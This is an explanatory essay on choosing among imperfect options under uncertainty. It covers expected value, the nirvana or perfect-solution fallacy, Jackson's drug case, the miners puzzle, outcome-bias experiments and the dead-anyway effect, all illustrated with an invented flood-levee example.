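# Acting on imperfect options when nothing guarantees success, and the danger of doing nothing

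## Choices in which every option may fail

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain, and part of ethics is the study of what people owe one another under the same conditions. Both fields include problems in which no option is sure to succeed. A doctor may have no drug that is certain to work, and a town on a river may have no defence that keeps out every flood. People in that position still have to choose, even if they choose to leave things as they are.

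Moral philosophers have often set uncertainty about outcomes aside. In the trolley problem, a thought experiment, a bystander knows for certain that turning a runaway trolley will kill one person and that leaving it alone will kill five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* surveys what changes without that certainty, starting with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it but will not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. It seems clear that she should prescribe drug A, even though it is the only one she knows is not the best, since either B or C is a complete cure.

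### The parts of a decision

A common way to lay out such a problem is a table. Thoma's *Decision Theory* uses the example of someone deciding whether to spend a year on a boat that may not be seaworthy. The rows are the person's options. The columns are states of the world, which are conditions that matter to the choice but are outside the person's control. Each cell holds the outcome of one option in one state.

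In this invented example, a town may face one severe flood, which would do 100 units of damage if nobody prepared. The town council can do nothing, build a levee (an embankment along the river) for 15 units, or move most households to higher ground for 35. The levee would cut the damage to 30, and moving would cut it to 5. The losses below include both cost and damage.

| Option | Loss without a flood | Loss with a flood | Expected loss at a 40% chance of flood |
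|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Build the levee | 15 | 45 | 27 |
| Move most households | 35 | 40 | 37 |

No option here guarantees that the town loses nothing. The first row is the baseline, which is what would happen if the council took none of the proposed measures. This differs from the present state, because the town is dry today but the baseline includes a 40% chance of losing 100. *Baseline* (2003), a presentation on assessing the harm from oil and chemical releases, draws the same distinction. It defines the baseline as the condition a natural resource would be in today had the release never happened, which may differ from its condition before the release.

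Officials often handle the baseline badly, though nobody can work out what a measure would gain without one. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, scored US agencies' analyses of new regulations, including on whether they described the likely future without the rule. The average score on this question from 2008 to 2010 was 2.4 out of 5. Of 72 rules, 4 scored zero because the baseline was unclear or missing, and another 15 scored one because the agency had asserted a baseline without evidence.

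Inaction means letting things continue on their current course. The town would suffer the same losses whether the council voted against both projects or never put them on the agenda. American environmental reviewers have long had to treat inaction as one option among others. *Considering Cumulative Effects Under NEPA*, older guidance on the National Environmental Policy Act, requires a "no-action alternative" as the baseline for the other options. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026) likewise describes appraisal as assessing the costs, benefits and risks of different options.

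The levee and the move are both partial measures, meaning that they lower the chance or the size of a harm without removing it. Disaster planners routinely use this idea under other names. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) observes in *Mitigation* (2017) that people often cannot fully prevent the harm from natural hazards but can substantially lessen its scale or severity. UNDRR's *Residual risk* (2017) covers the risk that remains even when effective measures are in place, for which a town must keep its emergency services ready. Behind the levee, the residual damage in a flood is 30.

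Engineers have a reason to prefer removing a hazard where they can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a factory that uses flammable materials. Its owners can replace them with materials that do not burn, or keep them and install fire extinguishers. As long as the flammable materials are on site, an unforeseen chain of events can still start a fire. This is a good argument for replacing the materials when possible, but it has no bearing on whether to install extinguishers when the materials cannot be replaced.

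### Expected value, risk and deep uncertainty

The last column of the table uses expected value. To find the expected value of an option, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. In the notation that Thoma uses, where *p* is the probability of a state and *u* the value of the outcome that an option produces in it, this is

EU(A) = p(S₁) · u(O₁) + p(S₂) · u(O₂) + …

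The "U" stands for utility, a number for how much reason there is to bring about an outcome. If we count losses instead of gains, the levee's expected loss is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 45 = 27. That is lower than the expected loss from moving (37) or doing nothing (40). A town that builds the levee will lose either 15 or 45, and 27 is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is.

The calculation assumes that a loss of 100 is exactly twice as bad as a loss of 50. A town that would go bankrupt at 100 should replace that figure with a larger one. The table also leaves out a great deal, such as deaths, smaller floods and what happens in later decades. Every real decision table is simplified in this way. Thoma reports the philosopher James Joyce's view that it is rational to use a simplified table to the extent that one is justified in believing the full version would give the same answer.

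The word "risk" has several meanings, and Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, illustrates three of them with smoking. Lung cancer is a risk that smokers face (an unwanted event that may happen), smoking is a health risk (a cause of such events), and the risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life may be as high as 50% (a probability). Professional risk analysts usually mean the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when the chooser knows the probabilities, and "under uncertainty" when the chooser does not know them or knows them only roughly.

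Hansson doubts that many real decisions fall on the "risk" side of that line. The clear cases are textbook examples with fair dice and coins. Elsewhere, people treat a probability as known because nobody can keep every doubt in mind at once, and they stop treating it as known when the stakes change. He imagines checking a revolver, concluding that it is empty, and saying that he knows it is unloaded. If someone then pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he would say no, and he thinks that would not be irrational. The council's 40% is provisional in the same way. Even if it came from a century of river records, it would deserve a second look before anyone risked the town on it.

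In some cases, no probability is reliable enough to treat as known. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, what probabilities to use, or how to value the possible results. The missing probabilities matter most for a table like the one above, so here the term means that nobody can defend any probabilities for the important outcomes.

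Some doubts about the 40% estimate don't change which option is best. Building the levee has the lowest expected loss if the chance of a flood is between about 21% and 80%. Doing nothing is better below that range, and moving is better above it. So if the council's engineers disagree about whether the chance is 30% or 60%, the council can build the levee without resolving this. But if their estimates range from 5% to 90%, and nobody can say why one is better than another, the council can't use expected value to choose an option and needs a decision rule that works without probabilities.

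### A partial measure can be the best option

Arguments about imperfect options involve three separate claims, which the flood example helps to distinguish. One is that a partial measure can be the best option available. At a 40% chance of flood, the levee is the best option, and rejecting it only because it leaves 30 of damage, without looking at the other rows, would be an example of the perfect solution fallacy.

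Like Jill's drug A, the levee will turn out worse than another option whether or not the flood comes, and a critic who says so afterward will be right. If no flood comes, the town will have lost 15 when it could have lost nothing. If the flood comes, the town will have lost 45 when moving would have held the loss to 40.

This criticism is decisive only if the right choice is whichever one turns out best. Suppose engineers must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single very heavy load crosses it, and the chance of collapse without reinforcement is 50%. If they leave it as it is and the bridge holds, that view implies they decided correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this contrary to common moral intuitions, and Hansson adds that such a standard is no use to anyone who has to decide beforehand. Expected value does better on both counts. If the patient's death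 counts as −100, a perfect cure as 100 and partial relief as 90, drug A has an expected value of 90, and drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.

There are serious objections to relying on expected value, however. The usual argument for it is that it gives the best total over many cases. In Hansson's example, if a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, then compulsory belts will in fact save about 100 lives a year, because chance evens out over so many accidents. It doesn't even out when the event is rare. Given a choice between a 0.1% chance that 50 people die and a 10% chance that one person dies, the first has fewer expected deaths (0.05 against 0.1), but nobody can say which will actually kill fewer, and Hansson sees no compelling reason to go by the average in a single case like this. The town also faces its flood only once, but the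 council's best reply, which Hansson allows, is that the levee is one of many decisions it makes by the same rule, and that luck evens out across a large enough group of them. That reply weakens as the possible loss grows, and he thinks it fails altogether for a catastrophe such as nuclear war.

Totals also don't show who bears the loss. Hansson describes a polluting factory whose economic benefits to the country exceed the health risks, while the people next door bear all of the risk and receive little of the benefit. The 30 units of damage behind the levee could likewise fall on a single low-lying street, whose residents might reasonably prefer the move even though it is worse for the town as a whole.

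Other critics object to the theory itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists infinite values, goods that nobody can compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk as the main challenges. A risk-averse council might well move the households, accepting an expected loss 10 higher to reduce its worst-case loss from 45 to 40. Philosophers also raise the problem of cluelessness. A levee will affect where people settle, whom they meet and which children are born, and these effects may matter far more than the flood. If the evidence about them conflicts and nobody knows how to weigh it, perhaps nobody knows which option has the higher expected value.

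### There can be a duty to take it

A stronger claim is that the council is morally required to build the levee. Jackson's case gives this some support, because we would blame Jill for prescribing B or C even if she got lucky and cured her patient. This suggests that her duty depends on what she has reason to believe, not on which drug is the cure. If so, people can still have a duty to take a measure they know is imperfect.

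But an option can be best without being a duty. Most people think that some good acts, such as giving away most of one's income, go beyond what morality demands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory has no obvious room for such acts, because it requires the chooser to take an option with the highest score. Someone who concludes that the council must build solely because 27 is the lowest figure has assumed a demanding view of morality that needs its own defence. That view is easier to defend for a council, whose job is to protect residents who cannot build a levee themselves, than for a private person.

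The duty may also conflict with other people's rights. Suppose the levee would slightly raise the chance of flooding on a farm across the river. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely a rights-violating harm must be before imposing the risk of it also violates the victim's rights. If any chance at all is enough, the levee is forbidden, but so is driving through a town. If some chances are small enough to permit, rights theorists need a limit, and they have struggled to find one that is not arbitrary. One proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on risk is that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable when it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. On that view, the council might have to compensate the farmer or protect the farm too before building the levee.

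### Believing that nothing works can cause harm

The remaining claim is about cause and effect. Suppose the council does nothing because it wrongly believes that no measure would make any difference. The belief then raises the expected loss from a possible 27 to 40. Neither of the other claims establishes that this happens. That takes evidence about how people behave, in particular that the belief led to the inaction. A council with no money would build nothing whatever it believed, and some people may decide to do nothing first and call the problem hopeless afterwards.

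The belief can also be true, and then it is useful. If the levee would collapse at the first high water, building it would lose the town 15 without a flood and 115 with one, an expected loss of 55. Not building it and leaving the households where they are would have an expected loss of 40, which is 15 less. But good evidence against the levee would not show that nothing works, because moving the households would lower the expected loss further, to 37.

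## Comparing options with one another instead of with perfection

The levee that would collapse at the first high water is a bad choice because the town has better ones. Many policy arguments fail to compare an option with the available alternatives in this way. No option in the council's table keeps flood damage at zero, so a critic who calls the sound levee a failure because it lets through 30 units of damage is comparing it with complete protection, which the town cannot have.

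### Demsetz's three errors

In *Information and Efficiency*, the economist Harold Demsetz (1969) used the term "nirvana approach" for comparing an existing arrangement with an ideal and concluding from the gap between them that the arrangement is inefficient. He preferred the comparative institution approach, which means comparing the arrangements people could really have to see which copes best with the problem.

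Demsetz was responding to a fellow economist, Kenneth Arrow, who argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that private firms would invest too little in invention, and that the government or another nonprofit body would need to pay for research. Demsetz replied that studying private firms alone cannot show whether the government would do better. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach*, a chapter sympathetic to Demsetz, compares Arrow to a skating judge who watches the first of two contestants and then gives the prize to the second.

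Demsetz thought that people who argue this way are prone to three errors. He called one "the grass is always greener," the assumption that a replacement will work because the present arrangement has a fault. Arrow discussed some difficulties with government research near the end of his paper, but Demsetz complained that Arrow never revised his claim about private firms in light of them.

Another mistake is the "free lunch" error, which ignores the cost of closing the gap between what exists and the ideal. Arrow thought that inventors needed to pass their risks to other people through contracts in which a seller delivers goods only if a stated event happens, and that too few such contracts existed. Demsetz asked his readers to suppose that running a market in these contracts would cost more than anyone would gain from it. In that case, their absence would not be wasteful. Mining companies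 likewise leave iron ore in the ground when it costs too much to dig up, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason.

The last error, "people could be different", is to blame an arrangement for human traits that would cause just as much trouble under any other. Insurers would cover more risks if people took as much care with insurance as without it, but people take less, a problem known as moral hazard. Arrow also blamed private firms' aversion to risk for some of the shortfall in invention. Demsetz pointed out that government employees dislike risk too, and that politicians are very averse to the risk of losing office.

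All three errors could occur in the flood town. A resident who has read about the levee's flaws might demand that the council move everyone to higher ground instead. She makes the first error if she hasn't asked whether the council can organise a move, the second if she has left out the 35 units it costs, and the third if her plan needs every household to leave when told to. She may still be right that the town should move, but she hasn't yet given a reason to think so.

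Demsetz's argument does not favour existing arrangements, though his admirers sometimes use it that way. The Fraser Institute calls the missing contracts a success of the market, on the ground that markets eliminate whatever costs more than it is worth. But Demsetz only supposed that the contracts would cost too much. To show that they would, someone would have to measure the costs and the gains. Someone who concludes that an arrangement is the best available because it exists has not compared it with the alternatives, and neither has someone who concludes that it is bad because it is imperfect.

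Near the end of his article, Demsetz applies a more even-handed test, in a passage quoted in Farmer Hayek's blog post *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015). He found the case for abolishing legal monopolies credible because governments can abolish them and the competition that replaces them works in fairly predictable ways. He thought proposals for the government to take over where moral hazard hampers markets did not yet meet that standard, because nobody could predict how the agencies involved would behave. Such a proposal could pass later, once somebody has studied the agencies.

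In the passage that Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reproduces, Demsetz accepts an ideal as a standard, provided that people compare every practical alternative with it. The critic of the levee mistakenly compared only the levee with the ideal of a flood that costs nothing. In the council's table, moving falls short of that ideal by 40, the levee by 45 and doing nothing by 100.

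### The premise that fails

The perfect solution fallacy is a close relative of the nirvana approach. Its steps are easier to assess when someone writes them out:

1. This measure would leave part of the problem in place.
2. We should reject any measure that leaves part of the problem in place.
3. So we should reject this measure.

The first premise is usually true, and people who defend a partial measure gain nothing by denying it. The second premise is false. In Hansson's seat belt example, belts save about 100 lives a year, and the road deaths that remain are no reason to give up that benefit.

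The second premise is also odd, whatever the numbers are. Doing nothing leaves the whole problem in place, so a council that applied the premise to every row of its table would have to reject the baseline along with the levee and the move, though one of the three will happen. In practice, people who argue this way apply the premise to the proposal and forget to apply it to inaction.

A better version of the premise is that we should reject a measure if another available option, including doing nothing, is better overall. That is plausible, but a critic who relies on it has to go beyond pointing to the remaining damage and compare the options.

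Some good arguments resemble the fallacy of rejecting an option because it is imperfect. Half a bridge carries no traffic, so a town with money for only half should not begin. That argument works because an unfinished bridge is useless, but it would fail against seat belts, which save lives even though they don't prevent every death. Other critics may mean that a measure costs too much for what it does, or that it will use up money needed for something better. The economic theory of second best also describes cases in which meeting one more condition of an ideal, while others remain unmet, makes things worse. Someone defending a partial measure can't answer these objections just by calling them fallacies.

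"Fallacy" may not be the right word for the nirvana fallacy. Žagar (2021), in *Four Critical Essays on Argumentation*, uses it as one example in objecting to the fashion for naming new fallacies. He sees no justification for calling it a logical error, since whether the reasoning is bad depends on the circumstances. He adds that older categories would cover it anyway, such as the appeal to ignorance, the neglect of qualifications, or *ignoratio elenchi* (proving something other than the point at issue).

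Žagar is right about the logic. The argument above is valid, but one of its two premises is false. His illustration supports him less well. It describes a driver who expects to arrive exactly on time because there will be no traffic at four in the morning, which is an overconfident forecast rather than a comparison with an ideal. *Ignoratio elenchi* seems to fit best among the older categories, because the critic sets out to show that the council should not build the levee but proves only that the levee would not prevent all damage.

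The new name is still useful as a reminder of which comparison is missing, but it does not change what either side has to show. People tend to value the same reduction in risk more when it brings the risk to zero (the certainty effect), so the false premise may be tempting for reasons that have little to do with logic.

### Sen and Gaus on ideals

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about justice. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls worked out principles for a society whose members all comply with its rules, and he thought this ideal should come before asking how to deal with injustice in actual societies. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen replied in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people who want to reduce injustice need to compare the arrangements open to them, and that a model of the perfectly just society is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

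Amartya Sen argued that people can compare two options without first identifying a perfect one, just as they can work out which of two mountains is taller without knowing about Everest. The people who campaigned against slavery did not have to agree on what a perfect society would look like, and they did not believe that abolition would produce one.

Sen also argues that knowing the ideal is not enough to rank imperfect options. Options can differ from the ideal in several ways at once, so the one that most resembles it may not be the best one available. In his example, someone likes red wine best and white wine second. A mixture of the two is more like red wine than white wine is, but he would rather drink the white. Similarly, if a town cannot afford to move uphill, moving half of each family's belongings would resemble the full move more than building a levee would, but it would protect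 the town less.

Gerald Gaus, another political philosopher, found a weakness in the comparative method. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), he pictured possible societies as points on a landscape, with height representing how just they are. If the landscape is one smooth hill, anyone who keeps walking uphill will reach the top. But if it is rugged, walking uphill may lead to a minor peak and away from the highest one.

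An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that there are four arrangements in a row, and that a society can move only to a neighbouring one:

| Arrangement | A | B (now) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How good it is | 60 | 50 | 45 | 90 |

A society at B that compares the neighbouring options will move to A, since A's 60 is better than B's 50 and C is worse. Although each comparison is correct, the society is now three steps from D instead of two, and it has no reason to turn back because every route to D starts with a loss.

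This is a serious problem for judging reforms one step at a time, but less so for comparison itself. Unlike Demsetz's nirvana, D is somewhere the society could reach, so "go through C to D" is a real option to compare with "go to A". Suppose a society that reaches C has some chance of reaching D and will otherwise be stuck at C. Ignoring the time spent on the way, the longer route has the higher expected value if that chance is above one in three. For the flood town, this means comparing plans that extend over decades. If households would invest so heavily behind a levee that they could never afford to leave, the council might not be able to count on "build now and move later".

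Gaus argued against using an ideal to decide which way a society should move. He thought that we know much more about arrangements close to our own than about distant ones, so the score of 90 for D deserves less trust than the score of 60 for A. A society that sets out for D gives up an improvement it could have had for a benefit that may not exist. Gaus regarded this as a true dilemma for people who believe in an ideal.

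### Choosing an option known not to be the best

So far the council has been looking for its best option without knowing which one it is. Sometimes, though, the right choice is an option the chooser already knows is not the best. The standard example is Jackson's case of Jill, who must choose among three drugs for her patient. She knows that drug A is not the cure, but she should prescribe it because one of the other two would kill the patient and she can't tell which.

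The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns a value of 100 to a complete cure, 90 to partial relief and −100 to death. On this scale, drug A has an expected utility of 90, and each of the other drugs has an expected utility of 0.

When people don't know which option is best, the one most likely to be best can still be the wrong choice, as Jackson's case shows. Drugs B and C each have a 50% chance of being the best, and drug A has no chance. But the probability of being best doesn't reflect how much worse an option is when it isn't the best. Compared with drug A, drug B does better by 10 half the time and worse by 190 the other half.

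On the same numbers, Jill should switch to B only if she learns enough to be more than 95% sure that it is the cure. If *q* is the probability she gives to B being the cure, its expected utility is 100*q* − 100(1 − *q*), which is higher than 90 only when *q* is above 95%. Even this threshold is too low, because setting death at −100 makes it only as bad as curing a skin complaint is good. If death were set at −10,000, she would need to be more than 99.9% sure.

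Another well-known case has the same structure. Derek Parfit used it in an unpublished 1988 paper, crediting the idea to Donald Regan. Ten miners are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal probability, and floodwater is about to reach the shafts. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block the shaft with the miners in it, all ten live, but if they block the other, all the water goes to the miners and kills them. If the rescuers block neither, the water divides between the shafts and drowns only the miner who is lowest down.

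| What the rescuers do | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers should block neither shaft, even though they know that blocking one of them would save everybody. Blocking a shaft would raise the expected number of lives saved only if they were more than 90% sure where the miners were.

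Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, gives a version with money. The middle one of three boxes contains $9. One of the outer boxes contains $10 and the other is empty, but the person choosing doesn't know which is which. She should take the $9. Spencer uses the case in a dispute over what makes a choice rational. Some of the theories he lists judge options by expected value and others by the worst possible result. By either standard, the $9 is better, because it is more than the $5 average from an outer box and more than the worst case of nothing. People who have doubts about expected value, such as those Hansson raised about rare disasters, can therefore still accept that she should take the $9.

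In the miners case, the right option is to do nothing. The rescuers leave the sandbags where they are, and one miner dies who might have lived. In Jill's case, the right option is to treat the patient. Both answers come from comparing what each option would do, with the baseline as one of the options, so the reasoning doesn't favour action as such. Anyone who quotes Jackson's case to show that we must always do *something* about a problem has misread it.

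Small changes to the facts can reverse the answer. Suppose the divided water would drown six miners instead of one. Blocking neither shaft would then save four, and blocking either would save five on average. A rescuer who goes by expected value would now block a shaft, but one who wants to avoid the worst case would still block neither, because blocking the wrong shaft would save no one.

### What Jill ought to do

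It is somewhat awkward to say that Jill ought to prescribe drug A, because if drug C is the cure, there is surely a sense in which she ought to prescribe drug C. It would be best for her patient, and she would prescribe it if she knew everything.

Philosophers deal with this by distinguishing several senses of "ought". The *fact-relative* or objective sense depends on how things really are, whether or not anyone knows it. The *belief-relative* or subjective sense depends on the chooser's beliefs. The *evidence-relative* sense, which Michael Zimmerman named "prospective", depends on what the chooser's evidence supports.

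Belief and evidence usually support the same choice, but they can differ when someone reasons badly. Suppose that drug C is the cure, but Jill can't tell this from the medical literature, and wishful thinking has made her 99% sure that the cure is drug B. Given her beliefs, drug B has an expected utility of 98 and she ought to prescribe it. But she ought to prescribe drug A given her evidence, and drug C given the facts.

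People who seem to disagree about partial measures may be using "ought" in different senses. A resident who says after a dry decade that the council ought not to have built the levee may be right given the facts, though building it may still have been right given the evidence the council had. But a council that ignored its engineers can't defend itself by saying it sincerely believed in the levee. The evidence-relative sense therefore seems the most useful for judging public decisions. It leaves open which evidence counts, since a council might have had poor evidence only because it never commissioned a survey.

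Some philosophers think that whether an act is right depends only on the facts. G. E. Moore took this position in *Ethics* (1912). He asked whether consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on the value of its consequences, requires people to produce the most *actual* value or the most *expected* value, and he chose actual value. He could still say that Jill deserves no blame for prescribing drug A, because he thought that whether an act is right and whether the person deserves blame are separate questions.

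The way people ask for advice provides a good argument for this view. If Jill phones a specialist and asks which drug she ought to prescribe, she wants to hear about the drugs. A specialist who knows that C is the cure but answers "drug A, given your evidence" has not helped her. Jill seems to have been using "ought" in the fact-relative sense, asking which drug is best given all the facts.

Hansson's objection to judging choices by how they turn out applies to this view too, because it gives no help beforehand. Jill may have no specialist to phone, and if she guesses which drug is the cure, she has an even chance of killing her patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that there must be at least one important sense in which she ought to prescribe drug A. It also reports that philosophers disagree about whether "ought" has one true meaning or several. Those who think it has several see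 no contradiction, because what she ought to do given the facts and what she ought to do given the evidence are different questions.

In *A Consequentialist Distinction between What We Ought to Do and Ought to Try*, Ingmar Persson (2008) proposes as a compromise that we ought to *do* what has the most actual value, as Moore thought, but ought to *try* to do what has the most expected value. On his view, Jill ought to prescribe the cure, whichever drug it is, but ought to try to prescribe drug A.

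This view keeps something from each side, but it has an odd consequence. Jill will almost certainly succeed if she tries to prescribe drug A. So on Persson's view she will have tried to do what she ought to try to do, succeeded, and thereby done something other than what she ought to have done. Persson accepts that people in Jackson's case know they will probably miss the greatest actual value by aiming at the greatest expected value, and he argues that consequentialists can hold both parts of his view without contradiction. That may be so, but someone choosing a drug needs only the part about what to try to do. Moore's followers, Persson and their critics can all agree that Jill should prescribe drug A. They disagree mostly about how to describe the choice afterwards.

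### Judging a decision by its result

People mix up these questions in everyday life more than the philosophers do. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments on whether people think worse of a decision when it happens to turn out badly, even if they know everything the decision-maker knew.

In one of the cases, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. This looks like a reasonable bet. If the figure of 70 applies to those who survive, the operation would give him an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years instead of 10, with less pain.

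Baron and Hershey asked twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate the quality of the thinking behind the decision to operate, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, students rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher after a success.

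The students do not seem to have believed that decisions should be judged by their results. Baron and Hershey asked eight of them whether they *should* have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no, though they showed the bias anyway, and one was unsure.

The first experiment had only 20 students, so it could not measure the size of the effect very precisely. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. They found a larger gap, with the physician's decision scoring 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient had made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90.

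But the replication makes one part of the original harder to interpret. Most of these participants thought the outcome *should* count, and only 44 placed themselves on the "should not" side. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after a success than after a failure (1.71 against 0.96), which supports Baron and Hershey. Some of the others, though, may have been answering the fact-relative question of whether the operation turned out to be the right thing for this man, which would not be a mistake in the same sense. Aiyer and colleagues also had no group that read the case without its ending, so their results can't show whether success raises people's opinion of a decision, failure lowers it, or both. The average rating after a death was lower than after a success but still above zero, so on the whole people did not condemn the physician's decision.

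In gambles for money, there is less doubt about what the decision-maker knew. In Baron and Hershey's third experiment, a man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300 on a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

They also judged him by what he had passed up. When he took the $200 and then learned that he would have won the $300, they rated his decision 9.3. When he learned that he would have lost the gamble, they rated the same decision 15.1. This makes an option like drug A or the levee harder to defend, because it will always look worse than something else once the facts are in. If people judge a levee as they judged the $200, the council can expect lower ratings in a dry decade just because doing nothing would have cost less.

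The last experiment set the result of a decision against its quality. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was betting on the colour of a card for both of them, and that each would win $20 if it was red. The classmate could draw from an ordinary deck or from a "mystery" deck with an unknown share of red cards. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck, lost, switched to the ordinary deck and lost again. In another, the classmate drew from the decks in the same order and won both times.

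The loser had reasoned better, because a black card is some evidence that the mystery deck has few red cards, which is a reason to switch, and a red card is a reason to stay. Yet after the two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. After the two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Baron and Hershey accept that results are sometimes relevant. When outsiders have little idea what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, so it is reasonable to hold an inquiry after a space shuttle accident but not after a safe landing. People can also use results to correct their probabilities for next time. If far more than 8% of a hospital's bypass patients die, its physicians should stop using that figure. In the same way, if a flood did 80 units of damage behind the levee when the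 engineers had told the council to expect 30, the council would have good reason to ask whether that estimate had ever been sound.

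## What a partial reduction in risk is worth

An estimate of how much good a measure will do is also what a council needs to work out what the measure is worth. The standard argument for making a harm less likely goes like this:

1. The harm would be equally bad if it happened, however likely it was beforehand.
2. The measure lowers the probability of the harm by a certain amount.
3. The expected gain from the measure is that amount multiplied by the size of the harm.
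4. This gain is greater than the cost of the measure.
5. So the measure is worth taking.

If a measure lowers the probability of a harm of size *H* from *p* to *q*, the expected loss falls from *pH* to *qH*, a gain of (*p* − *q*)*H*. For a given harm, the gain depends only on the difference between the two probabilities. If a flood would do 100 units of damage, cutting its probability from 60% to 50% is worth 10 units, and so is cutting it from 10% to 0%.

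If 1,000 towns each have a 60% chance of flooding, about 600 will flood, and lowering the chance to 50% will spare about 100 of them. If each has a 10% chance, about 100 will flood, and removing the risk will spare them all. About 100 towns are spared in both cases, and their residents benefit just as much when 500 other towns still flood.

The equality holds for cuts measured in percentage points. A measure that halves the risk is worth 30 units when the risk is 60% and only 5 when it is 10%. The starting probability also matters for a measure such as the levee, which reduces the damage from a flood rather than the chance of one. Such a measure is worth less when floods are unlikely.

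"Worth taking" means better than the baseline, though another option may be better still. The argument also assumes that the measure doesn't make the harm worse if it happens anyway. Some people distrust the argument when the cut in probability is tiny and the harm is enormous. But even when neither is extreme, many people feel that removing the last ten percentage points of risk, from 10% to zero, is worth more than removing any other ten.

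### One bullet or four

The economist Richard Zeckhauser devised a problem in which kidnappers force a man to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, but first let him pay them to remove one bullet. Removing a bullet raises his chance of survival by one in six whether the gun holds one bullet or four. Yet the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) reported in *Prospect Theory* that most people feel they would pay much more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four.

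Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, argue that a rational player of Russian roulette would pay more to remove one bullet from a six-chamber gun when it holds four bullets than when it holds one. They call the reason the "dead-anyway" effect. With four bullets, three stay in the gun whatever he pays, so he has an even chance of dying anyway, and then the money will be of little use to him. If he avoids those three, one of the other three chambers holds the bullet he can pay to remove. In the cases where he will care about the money, then, he is paying to remove a one-in-three chance of death, compared with a one-in-six chance when the gun holds a single bullet.

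The algebra is short if money has no value at all to the dead. Let *u*(*w*) be the value of being alive with wealth *w*, and let death count as zero. The most he would pay to remove the only bullet is the sum *x* that leaves him exactly as well off as before:

u(w − x) = 5/6 · u(w)

For one bullet of four, the most he would pay is the sum *y* for which

3/6 · u(w − y) = 2/6 · u(w), so u(w − y) = 2/3 · u(w)

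Since two-thirds is less than five-sixths, *y* is larger than *x*. He would also pay the same amount to remove one of four bullets as to remove both bullets from a gun loaded with two, which most people find even harder to believe.

A person can be willing to pay more to remove one of four bullets than to remove the only bullet, even if money keeps some value after death. Pratt and Zeckhauser illustrate their theory with someone who has 50 units of wealth and values an extra unit a fifth as much dead as alive. Applied to the roulette problem, their formula implies that this person would pay up to about 29 units to remove the only bullet and up to about 38 to remove one of four.

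All of this is consistent with the standard argument. The gain is one-sixth of a life in both cases, but money matters less to the player when he will probably die.

The dead-anyway effect depends on how much a person's money is worth after he dies. Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, show that the effect can reverse for someone who cares about his heirs and whose earnings stop when he dies. If he cannot buy enough life insurance, his family may need each dollar more after his death than before it. Each dollar paid to the kidnappers is then a greater loss when he is likely to die, so he should pay less to remove one bullet of four than to remove the only bullet. Pratt and Zeckhauser allow for this in a footnote. A parent who would pay more to remove the only bullet may therefore be reasoning soundly.

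The survey evidence doesn't settle how common either effect is. Breyer and Felder cite a 1987 questionnaire study by Smith and Desvousges in which, in most comparisons, people offered more for a cut in risk when the starting risk was smaller. The concern for heirs would produce this pattern, but Breyer and Felder don't claim that it explains the result. A simple liking for low numbers would also produce it.

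### When the public pays

If a public fund pays the kidnappers instead, the amount the player would pay himself is a poor guide to how much the fund should spend. The player with four bullets might have handed over nearly everything he owned because he would probably never get to spend it, but the taxpayers' money keeps its value if he dies.

Pratt and Zeckhauser borrow an idea from Rawls and ask what people would agree to before they knew how much risk they would face. If everyone had the same wealth, they would want each public dollar spent where it would reduce risk the most, whoever benefited. A public fund should therefore value removing one bullet out of four as much as removing the only bullet. Officials who start from what each person says they would pay should multiply that amount by the expected worth of an extra dollar to that person, which is low for someone likely to die.

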